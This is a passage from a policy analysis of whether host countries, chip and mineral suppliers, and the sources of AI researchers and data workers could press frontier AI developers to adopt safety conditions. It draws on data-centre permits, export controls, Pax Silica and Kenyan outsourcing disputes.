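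More than 20 bids arrived. In August 2026 the government provisionally awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, all of which had promised to exceed the minimum sustainability terms (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected*, 2026). Keppel expects to invest more than S$1 billion in its site (The Business Times, *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*).

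Few hosts can get companies to compete by offering to accept stricter conditions. Singapore can because more companies want to build there than it has room for, and it could in principle give bidders credit for safety too. But the four winners mostly rent space and power to other companies and don't train frontier models themselves, so they would have to carry out any safety promise through their contracts with tenants.

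### Google's cooling water in Chile and Uruguay

In 2019 a Google subsidiary applied to build a groundwater-cooled data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) puts the cost at $200 million. The company modelled the effect of pumping up to 169 litres a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, from an aquifer where the state had already restricted new extraction.

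According to the judgment of Santiago's environmental court, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the national water agency refused on 31 January 2020 to rule out that a predicted 60-centimetre fall in nearby wells would be a significant harm. The environmental assessment service asked it to clarify. A week later the agency replied that the water rights Google had acquired were probably already in use elsewhere in the aquifer, so the project might make no difference. The agency still called the company's information deficient, but Google had its permit by 24 February.

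The municipality and 14 residents went to court. In February 2022 Google proposed to cool the servers with air, and the municipality and 13 of the residents withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*. The last resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued and partly won. On 26 February 2024 the court ordered officials to reassess the effect on the aquifer, taking climate change into account. Google then gave up the 2020 application and said it would start again with an air-cooled design, according to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*. Google had made its main concession two years before the ruling, so the lawsuit and local opposition probably mattered more than the judgment.

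Google first planned two data centres in Canelones, near Uruguay's capital, that would have used up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google's Uruguay data center approved after reformulation*. In 2023, when Uruguay had a severe drought, Google submitted a new plan for one air-cooled data centre with two-thirds less capacity, according to Nearshore Americas' *Uruguay Greenlights Google Data Center Project*. The environment ministry approved it in 2024, subject to seven conditions, according to El Observador's *Data center de Google*.

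The ministry was less successful on other points. *Google's Neighbors* (Pulitzer Center, 2026), an investigation of the whole permit file by the group Amenaza Roboto, reports that the site will have 27 diesel generators for power cuts. If they all ran at once, nitrogen dioxide could reach about 17 times the legal limit. The ministry insisted that Google start reducing emissions at a much lower concentration than the company's consultants had proposed, but it accepted the generators. Cleaner ones would have cost an extra $16.3 million. That is less than 2% of Google's investment, which López's *A new data center in Latin America* puts at $850 million or more.

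The ministry also postponed the detailed emergency plan until the data centre is running, and its approval sets no penalty for breaking the conditions. The ministry had clear legal authority over air pollution and still did not get a small change to some generators. A ministry that asked for a say over Google's AI models would be asking for much more on much weaker legal grounds.

### Malaysia's preference for AI

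Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hosts while Singapore was restricting construction. Malaysia has since become more selective too. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that his government had limited approvals over the previous 18 months to two years for data centres unrelated to AI or other high-value technology (Newswav, *Approvals for new non-AI data centres halted, says PM*). It now rejects projects that come mainly for cheap water and electricity (Malaysiakini, *Govt restricting non-AI data centres amid energy concerns, says PM*). Anwar expected Malaysia to have enough of both for AI facilities for the next one to two years.

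Companies therefore have a good reason to describe their projects as AI projects. The policy also gives priority to the kind of data centre a frontier developer might use. Still, it shows that a government can make approval depend on a data centre's purpose, which a safety condition would also have to do.

### What the conditions cover

In all five countries, officials bargained over things that were scarce locally. Ireland asked for power stations, Singapore for efficiency and local investment, and Chile and Uruguay got Google to stop relying on water for cooling. Malaysia kept its electricity and water for the industry it most wanted. The companies mostly complied, because they could do so at one site without changing their operations elsewhere.

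None of the conditions that these regulators, courts and reporters describe concerns a model's abilities, a developer's risk threshold or safety testing. Five countries are too few to rule out such a condition elsewhere, and an unpublished private lease or power contract could contain one.

### A hypothetical permit with a safety evaluation

Suppose a country lets a developer build a 100-megawatt training cluster on condition that an independent evaluator approves it before the grid operator turns on the power. At that point, the evaluator could examine the developer's previous model, the building's security and the plan for testing the new model during training, but not the new model itself, because it would not exist yet. To cover the new model, the permit would need to set later reviews at which the developer must hand over a saved copy for testing or lose part of its power supply.

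Waiting for approval would be expensive. If the equipment cost $3 billion and lost its value evenly over five years, every idle week would cost the developer about $11.5 million, and an eight-week evaluation would cost about $92 million. A developer would want to know about the approval requirement before building anything, and would probably insist on a deadline for the evaluator's decision. If a government added the requirement after construction, that developer might comply, but the next one would be unlikely to trust the government.

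The condition might not be legal. A regulator can normally set conditions only for the purposes its governing law allows. Ireland's regulator, the CRU, issues its directions to grid operators under section 34 of the 1999 Electricity Regulation Act, according to its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy*. A developer could fairly argue that a model's knowledge of biological weapons has nothing to do with the electricity supply.

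Courts sometimes read such powers broadly. The Chilean court acknowledged that no law or regulation explicitly required officials to consider climate change, but decided that they should have done so as a precaution because the aquifer was vulnerable. However, climate change affects the water under Cerrillos, while a model's hacking skills have no such connection to where a company trains it. A government would have a firmer legal basis if it put the condition in a land lease or tax agreement, or if parliament passed a law. Singapore's parliament is already considering a Digital Infrastructure Bill that would set sustainability standards for all data centres, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), and a law of that kind could also include a safety duty.

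Officials would also have to find out what the developer was training. They can use the electricity meter to work out how much computing is possible. If the 100-megawatt cluster had 50,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, it could reach the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model in about 23 days. One of Singapore's 50-megawatt allocations, with half as many chips, could reach it in about 46 days. But the same electricity could run a chatbot or a weather model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need the developer's records or monitoring on the chips. Even then, the developer could do the most sensitive part of the training in another country.

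A developer could also move the whole project to another country. A training cluster does not need to be near its users, so before construction the developer can choose any country with enough power and suitable chips. Chatham House mentions Sweden, Canada and Finland, where a cool climate reduces the energy a data centre needs. A safety evaluation would give the developer a stronger reason to leave than the water disputes gave Google, because the evaluation could delay a model meant for sale worldwide.

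Developers could leave a host country more easily if other countries were competing to host them. If one country required an evaluation and its neighbour offered the same electricity without one, the neighbour would probably get the cluster. This could change if power becomes scarce enough, because developers might then accept conditions they would refuse today. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main constraint on AI by 2030, even in the United States.

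For now, a host government would have a better chance if it required the developer only to report training runs above a set size, secure the building to an agreed standard and admit an evaluator within a fixed number of days. The government could then learn about a dangerous model while the developer was still training it.

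## Chip supply, minerals and energy

A developer with land and electricity still needs chips, and no country makes advanced AI chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them using Dutch and Japanese machines and combines them with South Korean memory. Outside states therefore control several supplies that every frontier developer needs. Others export the minerals and nuclear fuel further back in the supply chain. Leicht, who doubts most other forms of pressure, concedes that the chip suppliers have real leverage.

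### From ore to server

An AI chip begins as quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. China produces the most raw silicon, but according to Liu, Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers, the thin silicon discs on which factories build chips.

A chip factory coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects the circuit pattern onto it. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it.

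TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading AI processors. It packages each one next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Other companies, many of them Taiwanese, assemble the finished chips into servers.

| Supply | Main outside supplier | Approximate world share, 2025 | Rough time to replace |
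|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | ten years or more |
| Photoresist | several Japanese companies | 90% | one to three years |
| Resist-coating machines | Tokyo Electron, Japan | 90% | several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | nearly 80% | two to four years |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, Taiwan | 70%, and about 90% of the most advanced chips | four to five years |

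The replacement times are estimates based on past attempts. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, and that people close to the project expected working chips around 2030. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, and high-volume production began there in late 2024, according to the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026). When Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona a year later, the chips still had to be packaged in Taiwan. Even Samsung, with decades of experience in memory, reportedly needed about 18 months to get Nvidia's approval for one version of its HBM.

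How quickly a cut-off would affect developers depends on what is withheld. If TSMC or the Korean memory makers stopped shipping, new data centres would run short of chips within months. A ban on new ASML machines would mostly limit how many chips the world could make several years later. A ban on servicing would affect chipmakers sooner, because EUV machines need constant maintenance. In every case, developers would keep the chips they already had and could use them to train another model. The shortage would affect careful and careless developers alike, unless the supplier could control who received the remaining chips.

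### What the companies want and what governments control

ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix earn a great deal from the AI boom and have no commercial reason to slow it. Chatham House describes ASML as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands, but the Dutch government can use it only by overriding the company's interest in selling.

The Dutch government's main tool is the export licence. Since 2023 it has required licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines as well as its EUV ones, and it has withdrawn some licences for shipments to China. EU law also lets a member state control exports of technology not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights, and a minister could argue that an uncontrolled AI system threatens public security. But ASML sells to chipmakers, so any condition on a licence would have to pass from ASML to TSMC, then to Nvidia, then to a cloud company and then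 to the developer, and each of them could object or go to court.

Taiwan has closer ties to its chipmaker, TSMC, because a government fund owns about 6% of the company. In September 2025, Taiwan also tried using chips as a threat by announcing restrictions on exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later, when South Africa asked for talks. Threatening the United States would be riskier, because it supplies most of Taiwan's weapons, while South Africa had few ways to retaliate.

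Companies can also work around their own governments' export restrictions. When Japan restricted exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Samsung reportedly obtained photoresist from a Belgian joint venture partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. The restrictions caused considerable alarm but did not shut down South Korea's major chip factories, and Japan lifted them in 2023. A Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024, which gives the government more direct influence over one supplier, although the fund still needs JSR to keep its customers.

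### American law and foreign machines

An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the company's EUV machines. Parts like this, along with American software and designs, give the US government grounds to control equipment made in other countries. Its foreign direct product rules allow it to require a licence for some goods made abroad with American technology. Brookings notes that these rules already cover some foreign chip-making equipment.

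Washington has used its influence mostly against China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that American pressure stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to China in 2019. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would go further and bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines there. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. Up to $9 billion in sales, roughly a quarter of ASML's 2025 revenue, is at risk.

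The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, as IO+ reported in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). This shows that the Netherlands is willing to disagree with Washington in public, but it was defending its control over ASML's exports and the company's sales. A dispute over AI safety would instead require it to give up sales to lucrative customers.

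American export law is better at stopping a foreign sale than at forcing one. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML ship machines to Intel, no American licence could override that refusal. Washington could respond by withholding the light sources for ASML's EUV machines, which would leave ASML with none to sell. That would hurt American chipmakers too, so both sides have a reason to avoid it. The United States could also retaliate with measures such as licence conditions on advanced AI chips and tariffs on semiconductors, which Brookings expects it to use against a coalition of middle powers that tried to reduce their dependence.

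South Korea is exposed to American pressure because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington withdrew the standing permission that let the companies import this equipment freely, then approved annual licences for 2026. If the Korean government withheld high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from American developers, the companies could expect difficulty renewing those licences. Japan needs American chips for its own AI plans. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

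In the bargaining model, these suppliers can threaten an enormous loss (*L*) but struggle to make the threat believable. Suppose a chip cut-off would cost a developer $50 billion, and the developer thinks it has a 0.5% chance of happening. The expected loss is $250 million, which is less than the $300 million it would cost to move the threshold in the earlier example. The supplier would do better to threaten something smaller that it might carry out, such as delaying a few shipments.

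### Congolese cobalt

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, mostly for batteries and heat-resistant alloys. In February 2025, with prices close to their lowest in nine years, it suspended all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the suspension with quotas that allow 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it exported in 2024.

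The price of cobalt metal rose from about $22,000 a tonne before the suspension to about $50,000 by the end of 2025. At these prices, 220,000 tonnes before the restrictions and 96,600 tonnes after them are each worth about $4.8 billion. Congo could therefore earn roughly as much by selling less than half the metal, and keep the rest for later. But it first lost months of exports, and some traders told customers they could not meet their contracts.

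Congo could sustain the restriction because its cobalt comes mostly from copper mines, which kept selling copper while they stored the cobalt. But the restriction was a weak threat to AI developers. Chip factories use very little cobalt, and data centres can choose backup batteries that contain none. Most Congolese cobalt goes to refineries in China, so a shortage would affect Chinese companies well before it affected American developers.

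### Indonesian nickel

Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in January 2020 so that companies would process the ore there. Investors, most of them Chinese, built smelters in the country. According to the Indonesian government, nickel exports rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Indonesia now mines more than half of the world's nickel.

The ban eventually lowered prices, where Congo's had raised them. The new smelters produced so much metal that the average price fell from over $25,000 a tonne in 2022 to about $15,000 in 2025, and several mines in other countries closed, which made buyers more dependent on Indonesia. But the research group C4ADS found that Chinese companies control about three-quarters of Indonesia's refining capacity, so Jakarta shares control of the supply with them.

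The European Union challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won the first ruling in 2022. Indonesia appealed to a body that no longer had any judges, and kept the ban. Indonesia clearly gained a large industry from the ban, despite legal pressure from a much richer market. However, investors could make money by meeting Indonesia's demand, while a developer could expect no comparable profit from accepting a stricter risk threshold.

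### Kazakh uranium

Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium, and the state owns about three-quarters of the main producer, Kazatomprom. The company has influenced prices by producing less, without an export ban. Its warning that it would miss production targets helped push uranium above $100 a pound in January 2024, for the first time since 2007. The price later fell, and in August 2025 Kazatomprom said it would cut its planned 2026 production by about 10%. The state receives dividends from the company and has raised its tax on uranium mining.

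Nuclear power attracts data-centre companies because it runs day and night, but a uranium cut-off would take time to affect them. Reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and their owners usually buy fuel well in advance. Nuclear plants provide just under a fifth of American electricity, and Kazakhstan supplied about a quarter of the uranium their owners bought in 2024, so at most about 5% of American electricity depends on Kazakh uranium. Canada and Australia could eventually replace some of that supply.

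### China's rare-earth controls

China's restrictions in 2025 worked much faster. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Manufacturers use these magnets in many products, including car motors, missiles and hard drives. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it lacked parts.

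The United States negotiated, and in the following weeks China agreed to issue licences again and the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software. In July the United States also said it would let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chips to China, which the US commerce secretary linked to the rare-earth talks. In October China expanded its controls to cover foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, with individual reviews for advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States reduced a tariff and suspended an export rule of its own.

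China obtained changes to American policy on AI chips within months. Several conditions made this possible. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes about 90% of the strongest magnets, so buyers could not avoid depending on it by importing ore from elsewhere. Its licensing office could choose which foreign companies received supplies. It risked little income, because its magnet exports earned about $3 billion in 2024, less than 0.1% of its total exports. It had also already faced American tariffs above 100%, so it could survive further retaliation.

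Congo has the mines but not the refineries, and it earns most of its export income from copper and cobalt. Foreigners largely own Indonesia's refineries. Kazakhstan has a state-controlled producer and a large market share, but its customers can wait out a supply cut. Unlike China, none of these governments could endure a long economic conflict with the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan come closer to China's market position, and their products are even harder to replace, but both rely on American military protection.

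### How a cheap material can stop a factory

A material's price is a poor guide to its importance. Yttrium, for example, is one of the elements China restricted in April 2025, and its oxide protects the inside of chip-making machines from the hot, corrosive gas that etches the wafers. Suppose a factory sells $20 million of chips a day and uses $2,000 of a material like this to make them. If the price rises fiftyfold, the factory pays an extra $98,000 a day, about half a percent of its sales. If the material runs out and nothing else works, the factory loses all $20 million in daily sales.

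Producers cannot always respond to a shortage by mining more. In a chapter for the Oxford Semiconductor Conference, Sethi, Allen and Lange explain that gallium and germanium are by-products of refining other materials, so a small rise in the price of gallium will not persuade an aluminium company to process much more bauxite. The markets for both metals are also tiny, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and 60% of its germanium.

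The chapter proposes adding recovery equipment to refineries such as the zinc plants in Ulsan, South Korea, and an alumina refinery in Gramercy, Louisiana. The output would cost much more than China's, so governments would need to help with grants, cheap loans or guaranteed purchases. But since the quantities are small, rich countries could reduce their dependence on China without rebuilding the whole mining industry.

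Stockpiles, recycling and new producers can together keep a factory running when a major supplier stops selling. Suppose a factory holds six months' worth of a material and needs a year to approve a substitute. A supplier with 70% of the market stops selling, while the remaining producers continue to provide 30% of the factory's normal use. If recycling and more careful use reduce the factory's needs to 80% of normal, it draws only 50% of its normal monthly use from the stockpile, which then lasts the full year.

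If the supplier had 99% of the market, the same factory would need to take 79% of its supply from the stockpile, which would run out after about seven and a half months. The factory would then be almost idle for more than four months. A 99% share therefore gives a government much more power than a 70% share.

Every threat also encourages buyers to prepare for the next one. In February 2026, the United States announced Project Vault, a mineral stockpile with about $12 billion in funding. A new mine can take ten years or more to open, but companies can often store material, use less of it or reopen an old plant much sooner. An exporter trying to influence risk thresholds would have to act before buyers had prepared, and could probably make a serious threat only once or twice.

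### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to secure these supplies through Pax Silica, an international grouping it launched in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Brookings reports that France initially opposed EU membership.

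Taiwan's status is less clear. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes it in the group, but TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports that it attended the June summit as a non-signatory. With Taiwan taking part, the group includes all the governments that control the chip chokepoints. Kazakhstan has signed but has also joined a Chinese-led AI organisation. Congo and Indonesia had not signed by the summer.

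The *Pax Silica Declaration* offers suppliers a weak promise of access to AI technology in return for their cooperation. Signatories say only that they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of this technology, including frontier models. They also undertake to cooperate on investment, minerals and the protection of sensitive technology. The declaration does not guarantee a number of chips or the right to use a particular model, and it sets out no procedure for a country that loses access.

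Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which Washington makes separate deals with partners that contribute different things. He reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused, and finds few concrete results so far, but thinks it is still the best forum available for its purpose. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could ask for more by negotiating together than by making separate deals, but each has a reason to settle first and get better terms.

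A second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, makes it harder to demand safety measures. The 35 countries that signed it in June 2026 endorsed "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. The statement also mentions "secure and trusted" AI, so a signatory could still argue for safety testing. But Washington could quote the text back to any government that attached strict conditions to its exports.

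On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", a term some signatories use simply to mean AI.

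The San Francisco text is mainly about theft, hostile control and supply disruption, but its definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose "misuse could pose significant risks" to economic or national security. Japan or South Korea could use this wording to put dangerous AI models on the working group's agenda, though they would need American agreement to do much more.

### Mineral agreements

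Several of Washington's separate agreements concern minerals. In December 2025 Congo signed a partnership with the United States alongside a US-brokered peace agreement with Rwanda. Under the partnership, Congo agreed to give American companies an early chance to invest in selected mining projects. Congo wanted investment and American help in ending the war in its east. Australia's October 2025 agreement came with plans for mineral projects worth $8.5 billion.

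In other agreements, the exporter gives up its leverage. In October 2025 Malaysia promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States. In a July 2025 joint statement, Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on industrial exports, including critical minerals, in return for a lower American tariff. Indonesian officials later said this did not include unprocessed ore. If they are right, Indonesia kept the ore restriction that had built its nickel industry but gave up some of its ability to withhold processed nickel.

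The Philippines, another nickel exporter, bargained over which country's law would apply in a planned Pax Silica industrial zone. In May 2026, a Philippine official said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity. Whichever account is right, the Philippines publicly insisted on keeping jurisdiction over the zone. An exporter is much more likely to win a dispute over local jurisdiction than one over how OpenAI defines a dangerous model.

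### Could an export carry a safety condition?

None of these restrictions or agreements made supply depend on a developer's risk threshold. Confidential licences or contracts could contain such a condition, though a government that won one would have good political reasons to announce it. According to New India Abroad, Helberg presented the project to Congress as a contest over who controls the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". Suppliers have likewise bargained mostly for money, factories, security and access.

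Export licences could still be useful for safety, because they often require the buyer to state who will use the goods and for what. Taiwan and South Korea could ask chip buyers to report the final location and owner of every very large AI cluster. If several suppliers kept compatible records, they would know which companies had enough chips for the largest training runs. Developers already have to give similar information for some American export licences, so the extra burden would be fairly small.

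Suppliers could set a stricter condition, making the next shipment depend on an independent safety test of the developer's latest model. TSMC and the memory makers would be better placed than ASML to apply this condition, since their products reach data centres within months. They would still need Nvidia's cooperation to trace each chip, and Washington would probably treat the test as foreign control over an American company. Washington would have less reason to object to a reporting rule, which suppliers could defend as protection against smuggling that Washington already wants them to prevent.

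## Researchers and data workers

Outside states have trained many of the people who build frontier models, and many more of their citizens prepare the data those models learn from. Liu counts talent among the parts of the AI supply chain that give middle powers bargaining power. But talent is much harder to control than chips, which depend on a handful of companies. A government that can stop a company from exporting memory chips can't make a researcher it educated stop working in San Francisco. Researchers and data workers live in dozens of countries, and a government that wants to withhold their labor has to make them give up their income.

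### Where AI researchers come from

The Paulson Institute sampled 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), 29% had first degrees from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe, but 59% worked at American institutions. The institute's think tank, MacroPolo (2020), found that 53% worked outside the country of their first degree. Only one in ten of those with American first degrees had left the United States.

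By 2022, American institutions employed 42% of the sampled authors and Chinese institutions employed 28%, up from 11%. Where American institutions got their researchers had also changed, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* and KrASIA.

| First degree of top researchers at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 37% |
| China | 27% | 38% |
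| All other countries | 42% | 25% |

American institutions would have kept three-quarters of their researchers in 2022 if every outside state could have withdrawn its own. These figures include universities and probably miss many people at frontier developers, which publish only part of their research. No equally detailed count exists for later years, but KrASIA reports that Beijing's Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors in 2025, ahead of Google.

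### Why a source country can't withhold them

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was born in the Soviet Union, grew up in Israel and took his degrees in Canada, but his bargaining power at OpenAI belonged to him rather than to the countries that had educated him. If Canada had asked him to leave over the company's safety rules, he could have refused. He was also free to leave whenever he liked, and he did so in 2024 to start his own company.

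Even China has struggled to get its researchers back. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, despite visa delays, suspicions of espionage and a much stronger Chinese AI industry. Ten had gone to Chinese institutions, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. His return gave China another developer but no influence over OpenAI's risk thresholds. A country without a large AI industry would probably attract fewer people back.

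A government could instead forbid researchers to leave. International human rights law protects the right to leave one's country, and past restrictions have harmed the states that imposed them. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for their degrees. The US Congress responded by tying trade benefits to freedom of emigration, and Moscow stopped collecting the charge within a year. Press reports in 2025 said that some staff at the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports, but DeepSeek could at least offer them frontier work. Most outside states have no comparable jobs for the researchers they would keep at home. Students would leave earlier, foreign companies would close local laboratories, families would lose remittances, and the developer would recruit in another country.

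### American visa limits

The United States can restrict the flow of researchers much more easily, because it controls entry to the jobs they want. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000, according to the EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. Indians receive around 70% of these visas. India's government warned that the fee would disrupt families, but it had little to threaten in return.

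The fee affects frontier developers less than most employers. It equals about five weeks' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year, but more than a year's salary for a university researcher on $70,000. It also applied mainly to people outside the country, so a developer could still hire a foreign student finishing a doctorate in California without paying it.

Other countries may gain some of the people who no longer go to the United States. In November 2025 Canada announced a faster immigration route for H-1B holders. This could help Canadian companies and universities, and perhaps Canada's AI Safety Institute, hire them, but a developer can also open a Canadian office and hire the same people.

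### What data workers do

Data workers, also called annotators, provide examples and judgements that developers use in training. They might mark the pedestrians in a video, choose the better of two chatbot answers, write a model answer or try to provoke a harmful one. According to Techweez (2026), data workers at the Nairobi centre of Sama, an American outsourcing company, also reviewed recorded conversations.

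Some of this work makes models safer. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending Sama passages describing murder, torture and child abuse. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that workers labelled these passages so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise similar text. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The lowest-paid labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

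Sama, which supplied labour that OpenAI needed for a safety filter, ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a related project that involved illegal images. OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

Annotators usually work for a contractor such as Sama, which pays a salary, or through an online platform, which pays per task. Either way, the developer can say it does not employ them. The contractor or platform can also move the work to another country without building a factory or waiting for a permit.

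### The Kenyan court cases

Sama also employed people in Nairobi to remove violent and abusive posts from Facebook. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022 over working conditions. Sama stopped moderating content for Meta in March 2023, and another group of moderators sued over losing their jobs. They alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI contracts formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

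Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024, allowing about 185 moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion claim, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The court also lifted orders that had made Sama keep the moderators beyond their contracts, according to The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*. The case was still before the labour court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

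Kenya's government did not use the ruling to press Meta. In December 2024 President William Ruto said that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles and that he had promised the company "nobody will take you to court again". Parliament passed a related bill on 19 August 2026, and it was awaiting his assent in late September, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). The bill would recognise remote workers as employees, but it would also make contractors liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. This would in effect free Meta from liability, as Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) explains. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, attributes the government's position to its desire for outsourcing jobs.

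### When the work leaves

Kenya had reason to worry about those jobs. On 12 March 2024, workers on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shared an email saying that it had stopped operating in their location four days earlier, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024). Workers told CBS News that the platform had sometimes closed accounts just before payday. Remotasks said it had paid for all work that followed its rules. Kenyan workers had begun complaining publicly that month, but the complaints may not have caused the closure, because Gold reports that the platform also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan.

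In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract, for labelling recordings from its smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. In February some of the workers had told reporters that the recordings showed people undressing and having sex, and Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Kenya's data protection commissioner had confirmed an investigation on 31 March (HapaKenya, 2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the publicity influenced Meta's decision.

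Kenyan workers have won the right to sue Meta in Kenya, and in a separate case a court let outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. These gains came alongside more than a thousand lost jobs, and Meta could find moderators elsewhere. The Guardian reported in 2025 that about 150 people were moderating Meta's content for Majorel in Ghana.

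Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 annotators each work 2,000 hours a year, and that moving their work abroad would cost the developer $10 million in retraining and delay. The developer would accept a raise of up to $5 an hour to keep the work where it is for a year. It would also accept counselling or limits on exposure to violent material if they cost less than moving. It would not accept a change to its risk threshold costing $300 million, the figure in the earlier bargaining example, because moving would cost a thirtieth as much. If several countries set the same minimum pay, moving would become less attractive, but the countries' leverage would still fall far short of $300 million. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the campaign group The Oversight Lab is asking for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of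 outsourcing. These demands are closer to what Kenya could realistically win than a change to a risk threshold would be.

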